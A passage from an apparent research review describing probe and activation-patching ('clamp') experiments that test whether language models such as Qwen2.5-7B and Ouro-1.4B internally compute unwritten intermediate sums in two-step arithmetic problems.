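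The objection to failed probes applies less to Yu's problems, which differ mainly in their numbers, but a probe can miss a digit even when the wording is fixed. On Kudo and colleagues' problems, which vary in their letters and signs as well as their digits, Merin's ordinary probe decoded d₂ at the last prompt token with 99.8% accuracy but d₁, from the same equation, with only 59%. The 90% rule would have counted d₁ as absent, although minimal pairs decoded it at that token with 100% accuracy.

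It is also unclear how far the objection extends to computed values. In small transformers trained from scratch on prompts whose wording did not vary, an ordinary probe read a computed value as well as minimal pairs did. Merin did not make this comparison for a computed value in a language model.

### Separating a computed value from its inputs

Merin then designed tests of whether a hidden state contains a computed value and whether the model uses that value. An example problem is a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 1, where b is 5 and the answer is 6.

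The hidden state may contain only copies of the 4 and the 1, which a linear probe could add. Merin therefore calculates a copy baseline, the score of the same probe when it receives the input digits directly. The probe has to predict the remainder when b is divided by 5, which is harder to get from separate copies because the remainder returns to 0 when the sum reaches 5. A score above the baseline shows that the model has combined the digits, though not necessarily by adding them.

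The next test changes the plus to a minus. In b = 4 − 1, b is 3, so a hidden state that holds b should now reflect the difference and not the sum. Merin removes whatever the copies can explain and measures how much of the remaining variation the sum and the difference each account for. Let D₊ be the sum's share minus the difference's share in problems with a plus, and D₋ the difference's share minus the sum's in problems with a minus. The test statistic is

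I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2.

If the hidden states favour differences regardless of the sign in the equation, that preference lowers D₊ and raises D₋ by the same amount, so it cancels out. I is positive only if the contents of the hidden states follow the sign.

A model might still produce a positive I without computing b. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a model that solves one-step arithmetic by combining many independent rules of thumb in its later layers. Such a mixture could make many combinations of two digits partly readable, including both their sum and their difference. The test compares I with N, the average share explained by the combination the problem needs. Merin simulated hidden states that contained copies of the digits and a generic mixture of them but no separate b. In 420 such data sets, I/N never exceeded 0.19, so Merin set the threshold for a positive result at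 0.30.

None of this shows that the model uses b. For that, Merin replaces only the part of the hidden state that encodes b, taking the new value from a partner problem. With b = 4 + 2 in the partner problem, b would become 6, and the answer should change from 6 to 7. If the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that encode b, the new hidden state is

h + UUᵀ(h′ − h),

where h′ is the partner's hidden state. Merin calls this a clamp.

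These directions may also encode the input digits, because a larger d₂ usually goes with a larger b when the sign is plus. Replacing them could change the answer just by turning the copied 1 into a 2, so Merin first removes the directions that encode the copy. In problems where Qwen wrote b before the answer, a clamp at the end of b's equation changed the written b to the partner's value in 30% of pairs with the copy included and 2% with it removed.

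### Trying the tests on known cases

Merin checked each test in cases where the right result was known, and the original version of the sign test failed. That version compared how accurately probes could read the sum and the difference. Merin applied it one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote b, where the value must be available because the model usually writes it correctly. The test gave I = 0.017, well below that version's threshold of 0.05.

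At that token, probes could read both the sum and the difference of the two digits almost perfectly. They could also read four random functions of the digits with 99–100% accuracy, because the hidden state identified the pair of digits and a probe could learn to assign any value to each pair. The same thing may have happened in Kudo and colleagues' preprint.

Merin replaced accuracy with the shares of variation described above and fixed the new rule before trying it on fresh cases. The rule detected the answer in Qwen2.5-7B and b in Mistral-7B one token before each model wrote the value, and gave no false positives in 420 new simulations. In small transformers trained from scratch, it detected a computed value where the model used it, but also at later tokens where the value was readable and unused. It also gave a false positive in one of 270 simulations based on that task. A positive result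 is therefore evidence that the value is present, but not that the model uses it.

The clamp also worked in the easy cases, where Qwen wrote b. Applied one token before b, it changed the written value to the partner's in 61% of pairs, while replacing random directions never did. Applied to the written b, it changed the answer four tokens later in 81% of pairs.

Merin's questions about cities and capitals are a harder case because the country is never written. Merin tested 1,038 cities for which Qwen2.5-7B knew the answer. At the last token of the city's name, replacing the country's directions with another country's changed the answer to that country's capital in 79% of pairs. Replacing the whole hidden state did so in 85%, and replacing only the directions that encode the city's name had no effect. Replacing the country's directions also had no effect at the last token of the prompt, where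 the country is readable but unused.

This shows that the clamp can find an unwritten value in a language model and distinguish a token where the model uses it from one where it doesn't. But countries are an easier case than sums, because removing the copy of the city's name left 99% of the country's directions intact, whereas the directions for b overlap much more with those for its digits. In the small transformers, removing copies sometimes took away so much that the clamp missed a value the model was using.

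### Following the intermediate result to the answer

Merin applied the tests to Kudo and colleagues' problems in Qwen2.5-7B. When the model wrote its steps, an ordinary probe read b with 64% accuracy before the first step. The model had combined the digits to a greater extent than copies of the digits alone could explain, but the sign test was inconclusive. In a small check on 40 pairs, replacing the hidden states from layer 12 upwards, at the end of b's equation or at the last prompt token, never changed the value of b that the model later wrote. The written steps repeat b's equation, so the model can compute b again from that text. Merin concludes that these tests can't establish whether the model had b before it began writing.

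Direct answers are closer to Yu's question. Probe accuracy for b was 63% within the prompt and 74% at the answer position, but the sign test was again inconclusive everywhere. The first clamp results provide little evidence because b also determines the answer in these problems. Merin had to remove both the digits and the answer from b's directions, which left only 35–54% of them.

Merin therefore replaced whole hidden states, which doesn't require finding b's directions. Five tokens lie between the end of b's equation and the answer position: a semicolon, the question's letter and question mark, and the "a" and "=" that begin the reply. If the model computes b at b's equation and passes it through these tokens, replacing their hidden states with those from another problem should give the model the other problem's b.

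The first experiment paired problems with the same answer, such as these:

- Original: a = 1 + b, b = 4 + 1, so b = 5 and a = 6.
- Partner: a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1, so b = 4 and a = 6.

A model that takes b from the replaced tokens should now answer 1 + 4 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem. If it instead gets its numbers directly from the equations, it should still answer 6. Merin replaced all five tokens at every layer, using 1,000 pairs that differed in d₁ and 1,000 that differed in d₂. The model had answered all of these problems correctly.

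The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs. When Merin instead replaced the hidden states at the token of the changed digit (the 4 in the example), the predicted answer appeared in 88–90%. So replacing hidden states can redirect the answer, and b evidently doesn't pass through the five tokens on its own.

This design can't show whether the five tokens carry forward a finished answer, because the answer is 6 in both problems. Merin therefore repeated the experiment with pairs that had the same k but different answers. For example, the partner could be a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 1, with the answer 5.

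| Hidden states replaced, at every layer | Predicted answer, pairs with equal answers | Predicted answer, pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| All five tokens after b's equation | 0.2–0.3% | 8.1–8.3% |
| Only the "=" before the answer position | – | 5.4–5.8% |
| The other four tokens | – | 1.1–2.0% |
| The token of the changed digit | 88–90% | 99.8–99.9% |

The 8% is clearly above zero, so the tokens sometimes carry something that affects the answer. It could be the finished answer, b together with k, or copies of the digits. Most of the effect comes from the "=" and appears only when the replacement includes layer 20 or later of the model's 28 layers. Merin located the effect after seeing the main result, so this finding is more tentative. The "=" is also part of the reply, so the effect there is not good evidence that the model had worked out the answer while processing the question.

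The model could also compute b at the end of b's equation and read it from there at the answer position, without using the five tokens. To test this, Merin used pairs that differed only in d₁ within that equation, so its last digit was the same in both. Replacing the hidden states at that digit gave the predicted answer in only 6–7% of pairs. So in most cases the answer doesn't depend on a value of b stored at its equation.

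Qwen seems to take the digits directly from their own tokens, in late layers. Replacing the hidden state at d₁ changed the answer in about 70% of pairs when done after layer 22, but in only 2–3% when done after layer 23. By layer 24, a probe could read the answer at the answer position in 77% of problems. This leaves few layers for two separate additions, unless the model combines k and d₂ before d₁ arrives. Yu saw something similar in the 72B model, where the answer became readable abruptly in the last layers without any clear sign of the preceding step.

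Merin's experiments still can't rule out that the model computes b briefly at the answer position. They also can't rule out that it memorized the answers, since the equal-answer problems contain only 240 combinations of digits and signs, few enough for a model to have learned individually. Guessing from experience is therefore harder to dismiss here than for Yu's five-step chains.

These results support Kudo and colleagues' conclusion for direct answers, in that the model doesn't seem to finish computing b while processing the question and then carry it forward. However, they come from only one of the nine models in that study, on two-step problems with single-digit numbers. Larger models and other tasks may differ, since Brauer and colleagues found intermediate values at filler tokens in DeepSeek V3. The order of the equations may matter too. Yu's probes found intermediate results in the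 trained Mistral when the equations were in the usual order, but only the starting value when the order was reversed.

### An unwritten sum in a looped model

Merin's one positive result for an unwritten sum in a pretrained model came from Ouro-1.4B, which repeats the same layers. This repetition could let the model do extra steps without writing anything. The problems were short stories with the answer a + b − c. For example, someone has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13, so the intermediate result is 60 and the answer is 47.

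Merin examined the hidden state just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer. When the story changed from receiving stickers to losing them, the state's contents changed from a + b to a − b. I/N was 0.63 in the main analysis and 0.57 with the carry and borrow also removed, against a threshold of 0.25 for these problems. But the intermediate result accounted for less than 1% of the remaining variation, compared with 11–15% when a model was about to write the value.

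Even this doesn't show that Ouro computed 60 on the way to 47. The test covers only last digits, and 60 has the same last digit as 7 + 3, where 7 is the last digit of the answer and 3 is the last digit of c, which is 13. The model could have found the answer first and then combined it with a copy of c. Replacing the directions for a + b throughout the first three loops changed the written digit to the partner's in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for random directions and 91% for the answer's directions. Merin found no sign of a running total at the end of the sentence that gives b, before the model has processed c.
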